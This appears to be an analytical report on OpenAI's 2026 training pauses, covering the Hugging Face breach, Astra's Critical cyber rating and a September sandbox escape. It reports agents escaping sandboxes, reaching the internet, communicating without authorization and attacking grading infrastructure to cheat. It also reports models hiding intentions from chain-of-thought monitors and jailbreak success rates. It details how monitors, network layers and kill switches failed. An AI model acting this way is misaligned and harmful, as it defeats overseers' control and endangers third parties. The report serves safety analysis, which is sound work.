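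The restriction also blocked a lot of harmless work. OpenAI restored "a more limited and secure path" for running code fairly quickly, again without giving a date. This path probably had rules similar to those OpenAI set on July 20 for the affected environment, where every workload had to run in a stronger sandbox and at first had no outbound network access. Under such rules, a coding task could run unless it had to fetch something from the internet.

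OpenAI then reviewed workloads individually. Some resumed under the new controls, while others needed further changes. A model could return to a workload only with a restricted environment, limits on network access, monitoring, review, and controls on the prompts. ExploitGym remained disabled, and even the less dangerous cybersecurity evaluations did not restart automatically. This process was much slower than the one in early July, when OpenAI restarted its cybersecurity evaluations on July 7, two days after taking the server offline. On August 26, more than five weeks after the first shutdowns, the company wrote that some research workloads were "slowly resuming".

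### The two-week pause in reinforcement learning

OpenAI announced its two-week pause in RL training on models intended for deployment on August 18. It did not say when the pause had started or finished, but other statements narrow the dates. OpenAI later wrote that the pause came after the Hugging Face incident, so it is unlikely to have begun before July 20, when the company discovered its involvement. The pause had ended by August 18, because ARY News' *OpenAI slows advanced AI development after cyberattack* (2026), a story from the news agency AFP, describes the training as having resumed under tighter controls. Counting two weeks forward from July 20 and back from August 18 gives these limits:

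- It began between July 20 and August 4.
- It ended between August 3 and August 18.

On August 18 OpenAI said it had slowed down because of the incident and preliminary evidence that Astra might have critical hacking abilities. Its formal conclusion about Astra cannot have triggered the pause, because OpenAI reached it on August 7, at least three days after the pause began, though earlier evidence about Astra may have played a part. The formal conclusion led to a separate stop to Astra work that did not meet stricter requirements.

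OpenAI's representatives described the motive in different ways. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company told journalists the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". On the same day, OpenAI's Amelia Glaese said that "everything that we're doing" was meant to prevent something like Hugging Face from happening again (*OpenAI Tightens AI Testing After Rogue Agent Hacking Incidents*, Outlook Business, citing CNN). In the statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI pauses frontier reinforcement learning*, chief executive Sam Altman mentioned neither the hack nor Astra, and wrote that the company had to meet the right standards for "the new level of capabilities in front of us". The timing suggests that the incident triggered the pause. But the new safeguards had broader aims, since OpenAI expected its later models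 to be more dangerous than the ones that broke into Hugging Face.

The pause included some of Astra's training. During it, OpenAI strengthened its research environments, attacked them to find weaknesses, and extended its monitoring to more workloads. It also moved staff to security, safety and alignment. OpenAI's August descriptions of the pause mention only reinforcement learning, so pretraining, other research and product work presumably continued. eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach* fairly called the pause "narrower than the word implies".

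OpenAI has described what it worked on during the two-week pause but has not said what result it needed before training could resume. It may have finished the necessary work in exactly two weeks, or it may have set the length in advance and done what it could in that time. Its posts do not name the person or committee that ordered the pause, but they do say that the Safety Advisory Group and the board's Safety and Security Committee reviewed the repairs.

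### The hold on the largest run

OpenAI kept its largest planned frontier RL run on hold for longer. ARY News called this the biggest training run the company had ever planned, but OpenAI was comparing it only with other RL runs. The run was for future versions of Astra, which fits Altman's replies to comments on his announcement. Yicai, a Chinese business news outlet, reported him as saying that OpenAI still expected to release a new model soon and that the held training would affect later releases.

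For this run, OpenAI did publish an exit criterion. It would first carry out smaller-scale training and evaluations to study the model's behavior, check that its safeguards worked, and gather more evidence of alignment. A small run that goes wrong wastes less computing power and produces a less capable model than a large one. But behavior that develops only with more training may not appear in a small run. OpenAI reviewed one of the runs behind the research model and found that the more serious kinds of unauthorized communication between agents, such as sharing data, had increased as training went on.

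OpenAI restarted the large run on August 28, two days after writing that it was still on hold. If the hold began with the two-week pause, it lasted between 24 and 39 days. OpenAI said the new safety and security requirements were now in place, but it did not say what the smaller runs had shown. Outsiders therefore know that OpenAI judged its criterion met, but not how demanding the criterion was. It is also slightly unclear whether the run had begun before the hold, because OpenAI had called it "planned" in August, while "restarted" implies that it was already under way.

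On September 1, some smaller experimental runs were still on hold, although the large run had restarted. OpenAI did not explain the remaining holds. The requirements for restarting were based on controls, not the size of a run, so a small experiment in an old environment could fail them while a large run in a new one passed. OpenAI may also have restarted its most valuable run first, though it had said that safety and alignment work would get priority. Later in September, it paused training a second time.

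### The new requirements for research workloads

On August 18, OpenAI wrote that it had "defined and started implementing" stronger security requirements for frontier research. Work was therefore resuming before engineers had finished all the controls, but each workload could restart only when its own environment was ready. The strictest requirements apply to Astra, models built for cybersecurity, and all other cyber-related work.

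Workload isolation means running untrusted code, including code written by a model, in a stronger sandbox. OpenAI now requires high-risk code to run inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. Code that takes over the simulated computer still has to break out of it to reach the real computer. The requirement also covers software that handles a model's output, such as a program that grades its answers, because a malicious output could take control of that program.

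Network isolation limits what the sandbox can connect to. The workloads in the July incident had no direct internet connection, but they could reach a server that had one. OpenAI now forbids direct and indirect internet access for high-risk workloads, except through a controlled service that supplies stored web content for specific jobs. It enforces the limits at two separate layers, the sandbox and the surrounding cluster, and is designing the controls so that workloads cannot change their own restrictions.

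The two layers help only if they fail independently. Suppose, as an invented example, that each layer has a 1% chance of failing during a run. If the failures are independent, both layers fail in one run in 10,000 (0.01 × 0.01). If both depend on the same server, one flaw in it can defeat them together, and the risk stays close to one in 100. OpenAI has therefore been removing shared services that might be vulnerable. The real risk is harder to calculate, because a model that gets past one layer will use what it has learned to attack the next.

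OpenAI has also reduced standing privileges, which are permissions that an account holds even when it doesn't need them. Before the incident, many research workloads shared the same credential for the package server. This was convenient for engineers, but an agent that found a way to abuse the credential in one workload could do so in all of them. OpenAI removed it from new workloads in early July, which was a sound repair but not enough to prevent the break-in.

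Finally, OpenAI is using its own models to run simulated attacks on its research environments and check that the controls still work. A single test before a restart goes out of date, because several harmless-looking changes over a few weeks can combine to create a vulnerability. This was the least finished requirement. In late August, OpenAI's existing security teams were still making initial assessments, and the company was working towards continuous, automated attacks.

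### Monitoring and the 30-minute rules

OpenAI had not monitored the evaluations in which the incident began. Its new monitoring rule covers tool-using RL training and evaluations of models at least as capable as Sol. The rule would have covered these earlier evaluations, since Sol took part in them and the research model was similar in scale.

Monitoring happens in stages. Small detectors inspect the model's internal activity each time it produces a token, a short piece of text. When they flag something suspicious, more powerful automated investigators examine the model's written reasoning, its tool use and the whole sequence of events for signs of unauthorized access, data theft, destructive behavior or attempts to defeat safeguards. Running these investigators only on suspicious cases saves computing power.

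OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after the monitoring system flags a concern. If the system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages staff, day or night. Staff then have 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to pause the job.

If both periods run their full length, an agent can keep working for an hour after the system first detects it, in addition to any time it was active before detection. In July, the agents took about three days to get from the internet into Hugging Face's systems, so an hour's delay would have been acceptable, but a faster agent could do a lot of damage in an hour. OpenAI is working on a way to end evaluations automatically if the people it pages do not respond, and eventually wants severe cases to trigger a shutdown without human involvement.

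The duty to pause puts the burden of proof on whoever wants the work to continue. On June 27, the on-call staff knew the alert was genuine and still let the evaluation run. Under the new rule, a genuine alert about a critical boundary should lead to a pause if the system rates it as severe, even if the staff think the activity is harmless. However, the words "expected to" leave responders some discretion.

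OpenAI tested its monitoring on records of the incident and concluded that the system would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The result is encouraging, but the test was not independent, because OpenAI had used its knowledge of the incident to make the monitors better at recognizing that kind of behavior. They may be worse at detecting new kinds.

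The monitors also depend partly on the model's written reasoning (its chain of thought), which does not always reflect why it acts. ARY News mentions 2025 research by OpenAI in which a model that knew it was being watched could learn to hide its intentions. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, told reporters that the company had designed its training to make this less likely. Reading the models' reasoning worked well in the runs that OpenAI reviewed, because the models wrote openly about trying to deceive their graders. If later models become less open, OpenAI will have to rely more on the internal detectors and on records of what the models did.

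OpenAI estimates that this monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the inference it monitors, though the figure varies widely between workloads. At that rate, if an evaluation uses 1,000 GPU-hours of inference (a GPU-hour is one hour's work by one AI chip), monitoring it takes about 200 more. If OpenAI has only 1,000 GPU-hours available for both, about 833 are left for the evaluation, so it can run about a sixth fewer attempts.

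Monitoring adds less than 20% to the compute for a whole training run, because the 20% applies only to inference. Suppose an RL run uses 10,000 GPU-hours, with 7,000 for the model's attempts at tasks and 3,000 for adjusting its weights. Monitoring the attempts adds 0.2 × 7,000 = 1,400 GPU-hours, which increases the run's total compute by 14%.

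## OpenAI's Astra and the Critical threshold, August to September 2026

OpenAI restricted work on Astra in August 2026 because test results suggested that the model might be able to attack well-defended computer systems with little human help. Astra was not involved in the break-in at Hugging Face. It became the first model that OpenAI rated Critical under its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI had written the rules for that level when none of its models was close to it, and their wording leaves room for disagreement about whether a partial pause satisfied them.

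### The rules for High and Critical models

Under the first version of its framework, the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), OpenAI rated models as low, medium, high or critical in four areas: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and autonomy. Each model had one score for its abilities without safety measures and another for the risk that remained with them in place. OpenAI could release a model only if the remaining risk was medium or lower, and could develop it further only if that risk was high or lower.

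In April 2025, OpenAI cut the four levels to two, High and Critical. According to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), a High model could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, while a Critical model could introduce unprecedented new ones. Severe harm means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of such harm before OpenAI releases a High model, and while it is still developing a Critical one.

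OpenAI also has some duties for High models before release. In cybersecurity, it must have safeguards against misalignment before it uses a High model at large scale inside the company. OpenAI explained that a model able to get past sandboxes or monitoring could keep the company from tracking every other risk. The requirement does not mention evaluations, where the Hugging Face incident began. OpenAI had rated one of the models in that incident, GPT-5.6 Sol, as High. The framework's general security controls for High models include isolating workloads, but only as one item in a long list of good practices.

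A model reaches Critical in cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions:

- It can find unknown flaws in many well-defended, real-world critical systems and turn them into working attacks of all severity levels, without human help. Security researchers call these attacks zero-day exploits, because the software's maker has had no days to fix the flaw.
- Given only a high-level goal, it can devise new strategies for attacking well-defended targets and carry them out from beginning to end.

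The April 2025 version also requires OpenAI to "halt further development" of a model that is Critical in cybersecurity until the company has "specified safeguards and security controls standards that would meet a Critical standard". OpenAI could meet this requirement by writing the standards down, even if no job met them yet. A separate passage requires working safeguards that sufficiently minimize a Critical model's risks during development. Under the two passages together, OpenAI must stop developing the model, write the standards, and then do only the work that meets them.

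In 2025 OpenAI had no such standards. It gave examples of safeguards only for High models, and it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary from that year, pointed out that OpenAI had not yet figured out how to respond to Critical capabilities.

| | December 2023 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-day exploits needed for Critical | "across all software projects" | "in many hardened real-world critical systems" |
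| Condition for developing a Critical model | Safety measures bring the risk down to high | Safeguards sufficiently minimize the risk, and OpenAI halts until it has specified Critical standards |
| If OpenAI forecasts that a model will reach Critical | Safety measures must be ready by the time it does | The model needs additional safeguards during development |
| Safety work during a halt | Allowed | Not mentioned |
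| Testing during training | Whenever effective compute more than doubles, or after a major algorithmic breakthrough | At a suitable checkpoint, if forecasts justify it |

### Who advises, decides and oversees

The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders from across the company, bases its advice on two reports. The Capabilities Report contains the test results. The Safeguards Report describes the ways the model could cause severe harm, the safeguard against each, how well the safeguards work, and how much risk remains. The group can recommend going ahead, more testing, or stronger safeguards. Its recommendations should be "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible", which favors a partial pause over a full halt. In 2023, OpenAI called pausing development or deployment a last resort, though a potentially necessary one.

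The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision. That person can accept the remaining risk and can decide without the group's participation. OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms. The board's Safety and Security Committee can demand reports and review decisions, and the board can reverse them. Outside experts may give opinions, but nobody outside OpenAI has a vote.

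OpenAI may also lower its requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. It can do so only if it publicly acknowledges the change, the change does not meaningfully increase overall risk, and its safeguards remain stronger than the other developer's. OpenAI did not cite this exception in its statements on Astra.

### The pause of August 7

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out critical hacking abilities in Astra. It had reached this conclusion the night before, from internal tests over the previous few days and the assessments of experts. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) lists the controls that the company was introducing for its more capable models:

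- isolated environments for testing
- sandboxes for running code
- restrictions on network and tool access
- stronger protection and encryption for the weights
- additional monitoring and detection

OpenAI paused any internal work with Astra that did not yet meet these requirements. They cover both weight security and containment, because a model that can break into well-defended systems is dangerous if it is stolen or acts on its own. OpenAI also promised to recommend security controls to the outside organizations that run its riskier tests. This was sensible, since the incidents that Anthropic reported in July had taken place in a third party's test environment.

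OpenAI had slowed some research before the announcement. The two-week pause in RL training, which began by August 4, covered part of Astra's training. That same week, Michael Dalton, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, told the Black Hat security conference that the company was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security", Axios reported. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had voluntarily informed the administration that it planned to delay Astra's release.

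By August 18, some of Astra's training and evaluations met the new requirements and were allowed to run, while "a significant number of workloads" remained paused. OpenAI gave no figures, so outsiders cannot tell whether most of the project was paused or only a small part.

Engineers moved safety and alignment work to the new environments first. OpenAI did not explain this order. One likely reason is that the company needed evidence from safety research about Astra's behavior before it could justify restarting other work. Another is that, under the 2023 framework, a halt "should not preclude safety-enhancing development". However, safety work can be as risky as any other kind. For example, testing whether a model will attack the systems around it is dangerous if those systems are real. OpenAI sensibly gave safety work priority without exempting it from the requirements.

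The August 7 decision also widened OpenAI's monitoring. The existing rule covered RL training and evaluations but not other inference jobs, such as using an agent to repair research code or process data. For Astra, OpenAI began monitoring these jobs too if they involved tools. The rule still doesn't cover jobs in which Astra only returns text.

### The evidence for the Critical rating

On September 1, OpenAI announced that it now believed Astra met the Critical threshold. OpenAI reported that Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. To reduce the chance that Astra had seen the answers in its training data, OpenAI also built an internal version of the test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. On this version, Astra succeeded much more often than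 Sol while writing far less text. It also found and used two previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI was reporting to the software's maintainers.

The benchmark scores do not directly measure the Critical threshold, because both tests start from known flaws. The two new flaws and the expert-led assessments are more relevant. In those assessments, Astra discovered unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and built working attacks on both.

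OpenAI's results are strong evidence that Astra can break some of the best-defended software in common use. They are weaker evidence that it can break "many" critical systems, because OpenAI described only one browser and one operating system. OpenAI also didn't explain how much the experts helped, although the first condition for Critical requires the model to work without human intervention. OpenAI was still right to apply the rating, because many other systems depend on browsers and operating systems, and wrongly calling a model Critical does much less harm than wrongly calling it safe. Under the 2023 wording, no realistic number of tests could have shown that a model can attack "all software projects".

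The rating did not itself stop any work. OpenAI had been applying the stricter controls since August 7, and it had restarted its large RL run for future versions of Astra four days before the rating. On the day it rated Astra Critical, it announced that the model's safeguards were good enough for release.

### Release with restricted hacking abilities

OpenAI had released Astra by September 4, but not with its full hacking abilities. A small group of testers would get access for advanced security work first, followed by users of Daybreak Blue, an OpenAI access program for defensive security. For everyone else, OpenAI had trained the model to refuse harmful hacking requests and used separate software to catch misuse that got past the refusals. The model refused a wider range of requests from accounts that OpenAI considered risky.

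In OpenAI's tests with jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around a model's safety training, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for Sol. About one request in 12 therefore got past Astra's own refusals, compared with two in five for Sol. This is a large improvement, but a patient attacker can try more than once. If ten attempts each had an independent 8.5% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeded would be

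1 − 0.915¹⁰ ≈ 0.59

or about 59%. Real attempts are not independent, and a success here means only that the model did not refuse. OpenAI's other safeguards might still stop the attack, and they have more chances to notice an attacker who keeps trying.

To test whether Astra would act without authorization, OpenAI used the hardest tasks from ExploitGym, the evaluation behind the Hugging Face incident. It added tempting targets in the surrounding security infrastructure that a model could attack to cheat. Sol, without its production safeguards, tried this in 56% of the tests that simulated the benchmark. Astra never did, and it solved some of the tasks legitimately. In another test, Astra never tried to get around an automatic reviewer that had rejected one of its actions.

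These results are encouraging, though OpenAI had designed the first test around a failure it already knew about. Finding zero attempts also doesn't prove that the true rate is zero, since zero in 100 tests, for example, would be compatible with a rate of up to about 3% at the 95% confidence level. Good behavior in one version doesn't guarantee good behavior in the next. *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reported that OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it "didn't quite meet the bar".

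A more serious concern is that Astra may be harder to monitor. The monitors that OpenAI introduced on August 7 read the model's chain of thought, so they work less well if the model can do difficult reasoning without writing it down. *Pause OpenAI, now* (Marcus, 2026) quotes the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who found that Astra seemed able to solve hard competition mathematics "entirely in its head". Earlier models could solve only basic word problems that way. A cyberattack would be harder to hide, because it is much longer than a mathematics problem and the model has to use tools, which leaves a record. OpenAI can also use its internal detectors. But if Greenblatt is right, one of the controls that justified continuing work on Astra was weaker for Astra than for earlier models.

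The restrictions also hinder defenders. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged the restrictions would prevent some legitimate work by agencies and businesses to repair their own systems. False alarms can also interrupt tasks that seem unrelated to security, especially during long agent runs. In ChatGPT, the user may be able to review the action and continue, but a task run through OpenAI's API stops.

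### Whether OpenAI had to halt Astra's development

The argument that OpenAI broke its own framework has five steps:

1. OpenAI must halt development of a Critical model until it has specified Critical standards.
2. Astra counted as Critical from August 7.
3. OpenAI had not specified Critical standards by then.
4. Halting development means stopping all training that could make the model more capable.
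5. OpenAI continued some of Astra's training.

The duty to halt is in the framework, and OpenAI confirmed that some training continued. The rest is open to argument.

OpenAI's best reply is that a "cannot rule out" judgment did not make Astra a Critical model. The halt clause applies to a model with certain capabilities, and under the framework the Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence before determining that a model has crossed a threshold. In less certain cases, the framework requires only that OpenAI start work on safeguards when a model appears likely to cross a threshold, and add safeguards during development if it forecasts that a model will reach Critical. OpenAI did both in August.

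However, OpenAI itself treats any single round of tests as a lower bound on what a model can do. If tests can't rule out a dangerous ability, waiting for proof means continuing to train a model that may already have it. Anthropic's framework at the time of Claude Opus 4 required stronger protections when such an ability couldn't be ruled out. OpenAI's 2023 framework also includes a worked example close to the Astra case, in which a new prompting technique leads OpenAI to forecast that a model in training will reach critical hacking ability within six months. The company stops training that model until its safety measures are ready.

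The 2023 example supports a halt, but the 2025 text, which was in force in August, requires only additional safeguards in response to a forecast. OpenAI therefore has the better argument about "cannot rule out" under that text. That argument stopped applying on September 1, when OpenAI rated Astra Critical while still training its future versions. From then on, OpenAI could comply only if it had specified the missing standards.

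OpenAI may have already set its Critical standards by then. It listed its strengthened controls on August 7 and described them in more detail on August 18. If these controls were the Critical standards, OpenAI's duty to halt ended before the formal rating, and it only still had to meet the standards. A partial pause is a natural way to do that.

But a list of controls is a weak standard, because "restricted network access" could describe a sandbox with no outside connections or one with a few known holes. OpenAI had also said it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on August 18 that the rewrite was still under way. OpenAI planned to bring its monitoring, alignment and security requirements together across training and deployment. Its September 1 rating still used the two conditions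 from April 2025. The lack of a published standard is the weakest part of OpenAI's case, although its stated expectation was not a promise and the halt clause does not require publication.

The remaining disagreement is over what "halt further development" means. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a 2025 commentary, summarized critical capability on the original scale as "do not train further, ideally roll back to previous checkpoint". This is close to the ordinary meaning of the words, by which a company that keeps training a model in approved environments has restricted its development but not halted it.

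The better argument for a partial pause is that OpenAI's rule is meant to minimize the risk of severe harm during development, and stopping a job that is already well protected does little to reduce that risk. A complete halt would also stop the evaluations that measure how dangerous the model is and the alignment training that might make it safer.

This argument works well for evaluations and internal use, which don't change the model, but less well for training. An RL run may have every control the current model needs, yet produce a more capable model that needs stronger controls in every job that uses it. In the notation used earlier, the run raises *c*, which can add to R(*c*, *a*) for all later workloads. A developer that checks each job only against the current model could approve a series of runs that each look safe and end up with a model it cannot contain.

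A halt on training to increase capability, with exceptions for evaluation and safety work, would have dealt with this problem. The 2023 framework came close to such a rule. OpenAI partly took this approach in August by pausing its largest RL run while smaller training continued. Pausing by workload was reasonable, but OpenAI should have limited how much more capable Astra could become before the new controls were ready everywhere.

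Other critics thought the wording mattered less than who applied it. Marcus called for a pause of OpenAI itself because he did not trust the company's judgment. His objection has some force, since the same leadership that wanted to release Astra also decided what "halt" required. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, argued in Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* that keeping humans in charge "will take more than a unilateral temporary pause." He called on governments to stop the development of superhuman autonomous systems. A stricter reading of OpenAI's framework would not satisfy him, because it would still be voluntary and bind only one company.

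### The case for an earlier pause

About four weeks before releasing Astra, OpenAI learned that the model might be Critical. Most of its development must have been finished by then, without the controls that the company considers necessary for a Critical model. A rule meant to make development safe is of limited use if the test that triggers it comes near the end of development.

OpenAI had some warning. It had first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February, and by late July it knew that less capable models had broken out of its research environment. Dan Shipper, who runs the media and software company Every, told Axios that researchers were worried because the problem was "apparently more long-term and widespread" than they had first thought. OpenAI's 2023 promise to test whenever effective compute more than doubled might have produced an earlier warning about Astra, but in the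 2025 version OpenAI left the timing of tests during development to its own forecasts.

In OpenAI's defense, a model's abilities can improve suddenly, and a developer cannot measure an ability before the model has it. The company had also paused a lot of work in July, before it had any formal finding about Astra. Stopping in the spring would have meant giving up months of research because of a forecast.

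But OpenAI could have prepared without stopping. In June 2025, before any of its models reached High in biology, it announced extra safeguards and testing. It could have done the same for Critical in cybersecurity by writing the standards and building the secure environments while its models were still at High. In April 2025, nearly sixteen months before the Astra results, it had acknowledged that it still had to specify those standards.

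## OpenAI's eleven-day pause, September to October 2026

On September 20, 2026, about three weeks after OpenAI restarted its largest RL run, an agent in a different training run got past the company's internet restrictions and questioned a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, then paused most work on its most capable models until October 1. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training a second time* that the security upgrades made after the Hugging Face incident had not been enough. The agent did little harm this time. Because OpenAI had written a safety case for the run, it could identify which of its assumptions had failed.

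### How a safety case for a training run works

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is safe enough to deploy in a particular setting. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applied the idea to development, including training, as well as deployment, although it was written mainly with internal deployment in mind.

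A safety case for a training run starts from a claim, such as "continuing this RL run in this environment is acceptably safe". The claim depends on assumptions about the environment, the model and the people watching it, and evidence supports those assumptions. If one assumption is that agents can't leave the sandbox, the evidence might be a record of skilled attackers failing to get out. The rest of the case explains why the claim follows if the assumptions are true.

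In its September safety case, OpenAI assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded, according to the company's incident report, quoted in Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The second assumption matters only if the first one fails. Detection doesn't stop anything by itself, so the argument also depends on a third assumption, that someone or something will end the run in time.

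Let *p* be the chance that an agent escapes during a run, *m* the chance that monitoring misses the escape, and *s* the chance that the response comes too late even though monitoring worked. The chance of an escape that nobody stops in time is

*p* × (*m* + (1 − *m*) × *s*)

With invented values of 1% for *p*, 5% for *m* and 10% for *s*, this is 0.01 × (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.1) = 0.00145, or about one in 690. A developer that forgot about slow responses would leave out *s* and get one in 2,000, about a third of the full figure. Once an agent has escaped, *p* is 1 and the chance rises to 14.5%, or about one in seven.

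When an assumption fails, the developer loses a reason for believing that the run is safe, though the failure doesn't prove that the run is dangerous. The developer then has to repair the assumption or find an argument that works without it. Other runs often rely on the same assumption. If ten runs depend on the same network restrictions and an agent in one of them gets through, the safety cases for the other nine are weakened too, even if their agents have behaved perfectly.

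### Two and a half hours to stop the run

OpenAI's monitoring flagged the escape within 15 minutes, and a human responder began reviewing the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. The second assumption therefore held. The run was supposed to stop automatically but didn't, and staff stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after the reviewer acknowledged the alert. In total, the agent may have had up to two hours and 48 minutes between escaping and being shut down.

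OpenAI's August rule gave staff 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm before they were expected to pause the job. This alert was genuine. The rule seems to have been meant for cases like this, in which a model reached the live internet against its restrictions. If the rule applied, the run should have ended within about 48 minutes of the escape, but it continued for roughly two hours beyond that.

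TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) described this in its headline as a failed kill switch. That is accurate, but people could also have stopped the run themselves much sooner. Business Standard reports that when the run did not stop automatically, there was confusion about whether it should have been stopped at all. Some staff may have assumed the run was allowed because it was still going, and an unreliable automatic stop can be worse than none if people wait for it to act.

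OpenAI has since proposed that a training job should pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert within a set time, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*. This would help when the on-call engineer is asleep, but it would not have helped on September 20, when somebody was looking at the alert within minutes. A better rule for that case would stop the job after 30 minutes unless a named person has ruled the alert false, so that software would enforce the August expectation.

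Control Room, which OpenAI introduced in November, reduces only how long a job takes to stop after the order, which someone still has to give.

### From one run to the most capable models

After stopping the affected run, OpenAI decided to pause "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models. It said it was defining tool use broadly, so borderline jobs would stop too. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) also lists training, evaluation and tool-based use, though most headlines mentioned only training.

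| Work | What OpenAI did | Condition for resuming |
|---|---|---|
| The affected training run | Stopped it on September 20 | None, because OpenAI will not resume training that model |
| Other training, evaluation and tool-using inference of the most capable models | Paused it | OpenAI confirms that the gap is closed and carries out further red-teaming |
| Text-only inference with those models | Not included in the announced pause | Not applicable |
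| Work on less capable models | Not included in the announced pause | Not applicable |
| Public products | Continued | Not applicable |

OpenAI widened the pause because the gap weakened the safety case for any job behind the same network restrictions. It did not claim that the other models had misbehaved.

The decision to abandon the affected model is harder to explain. OpenAI said that it would not resume the training "even though the existing reward signal already correctly penalised this behaviour", so more training might have made such behavior rarer. But the model had also learned that looking for a way out can work, and a penalty may teach a model to avoid getting caught rather than to respect the restriction. OpenAI could have gone back to an earlier checkpoint, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview in February. Abandoning the whole run discards more training, but OpenAI then doesn't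 have to argue that an earlier copy of the same model is trustworthy.

This model was not GPT-6.1 Astra, whose release OpenAI cancelled a few days later. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by thezvi, quotes a Wall Street Journal report in which OpenAI said that GPT-6.1 Astra was a separate case from the paused models. The pause therefore seems to have been about models beyond the one OpenAI was preparing to release.

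### Conflicting dates and causes

OpenAI's incident report dates the incident to September 20. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents*, which came from a syndicated feed, gives September 2, which is almost certainly a mistake, perhaps a lost zero. Kahn's article of September 26 placed the escape on the previous weekend, and September 20 was a Sunday. If the incident had happened on September 2, the restart would have come 29 days later instead of eleven.

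Accounts of the pause also disagree about its cause. The Associated Press tied it to incidents over the summer in which OpenAI's agents had probed US government websites. IT之家 connected it with a growing number of reports about agents getting into sensitive places. It also dated the announcement to September 29, three days after Kahn had written about it. According to OpenAI's own report, the September 20 incident exposed the gap and the company "therefore" stopped the run, then decided on the wider pause. The exit criteria fit this account, since the first one is about closing that gap. The summer incidents may have made OpenAI more cautious, but OpenAI did not give them as the reason for the pause.

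OpenAI gives the length of the pause as eleven days, from September 20 to October 1. But the company decided on the wider pause after it had stopped the first run, and Kahn's article shows only that it had made that decision by September 26. Most of the affected work was therefore idle for between five and eleven days.

### What OpenAI fixed before restarting

OpenAI announced both exit criteria while the pause was still in force, which it had not done for the two-week pause in the summer. The first required the gap to be closed. The second, read literally, required only some red-teaming, so OpenAI could have met it whatever the red team found.

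The second criterion led to most of the security fixes. OpenAI set teams of AI agents to attack its restricted research environments. The agents found unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in how OpenAI had set up its own services, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. They used these weaknesses to escape from sandboxes, move between systems, reach the live internet and communicate with agents they were supposed to be isolated from. OpenAI patched software, tightened its network restrictions, and improved its monitoring and its systems for shutting jobs down.

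If OpenAI had waited only for the first criterion, it would have restarted its most capable models in an environment with several other ways out. It had done something similar on July 7, when it closed the holes it knew about and restarted the cybersecurity evaluations that led to the Hugging Face break-in.

One of the flaws was in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that Brotli's source code had contained a fix since February, but nobody then knew that the error was a security problem, and there had been no new release. A company that installed every official update would still have had the flaw. A realistic attack found it, though a checklist of good security practice would have missed it.

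OpenAI also blocked the gap itself at two independent layers and limited web requests to approved sites, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models*. The company had already said in August that it enforced network limits at two separate layers, but evidently some routes out did not yet have both.

OpenAI said its red team had found no easy way for agents to get onto the internet without its monitors detecting it. This leaves open the possibility of difficult routes, and of easy ones that would have set off an alarm. The standard is sensible, since nobody can show that a complicated system has no flaws left. But the safety case still relies on monitoring, and therefore on people or software acting quickly on alerts, which is where the response failed on September 20.

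It is also unclear how capable the attacking models were. OpenAI had paused tool-using inference with its most capable models, and a model needs tools to attack a sandbox. Either the company made an exception for red-teaming, or it tested the environments with weaker models than they were meant to contain. An exception would be reasonable if the tests ran under extra controls, but using weaker models would make the results less convincing.

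### The restart and training without the internet

OpenAI resumed RL training and internal inference with its frontier models on October 1 but did not disclose this until October 23. For more than three weeks, anyone relying on its public statements would have thought the pause was still in force. Some of the delay in publishing technical details was justified. Chief executive Sam Altman had said that other companies would decide whether to disclose vulnerabilities that agents found in their systems, and publishing the Brotli flaw before a fix existed would have helped attackers. But neither reason applies to disclosing that training had restarted.

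Since the restart, OpenAI has kept live internet access out of frontier training. In August it had forbidden such access for high-risk workloads, and in November it described training without it as "the responsible approach" for frontier models in general. In addition to the sandboxes and virtual machines, another boundary cuts the whole cluster off from the internet. OpenAI also now runs continuous red-teaming, in which teams of its strongest models try to reach the internet, escape, or contact agents they should not be able to reach.

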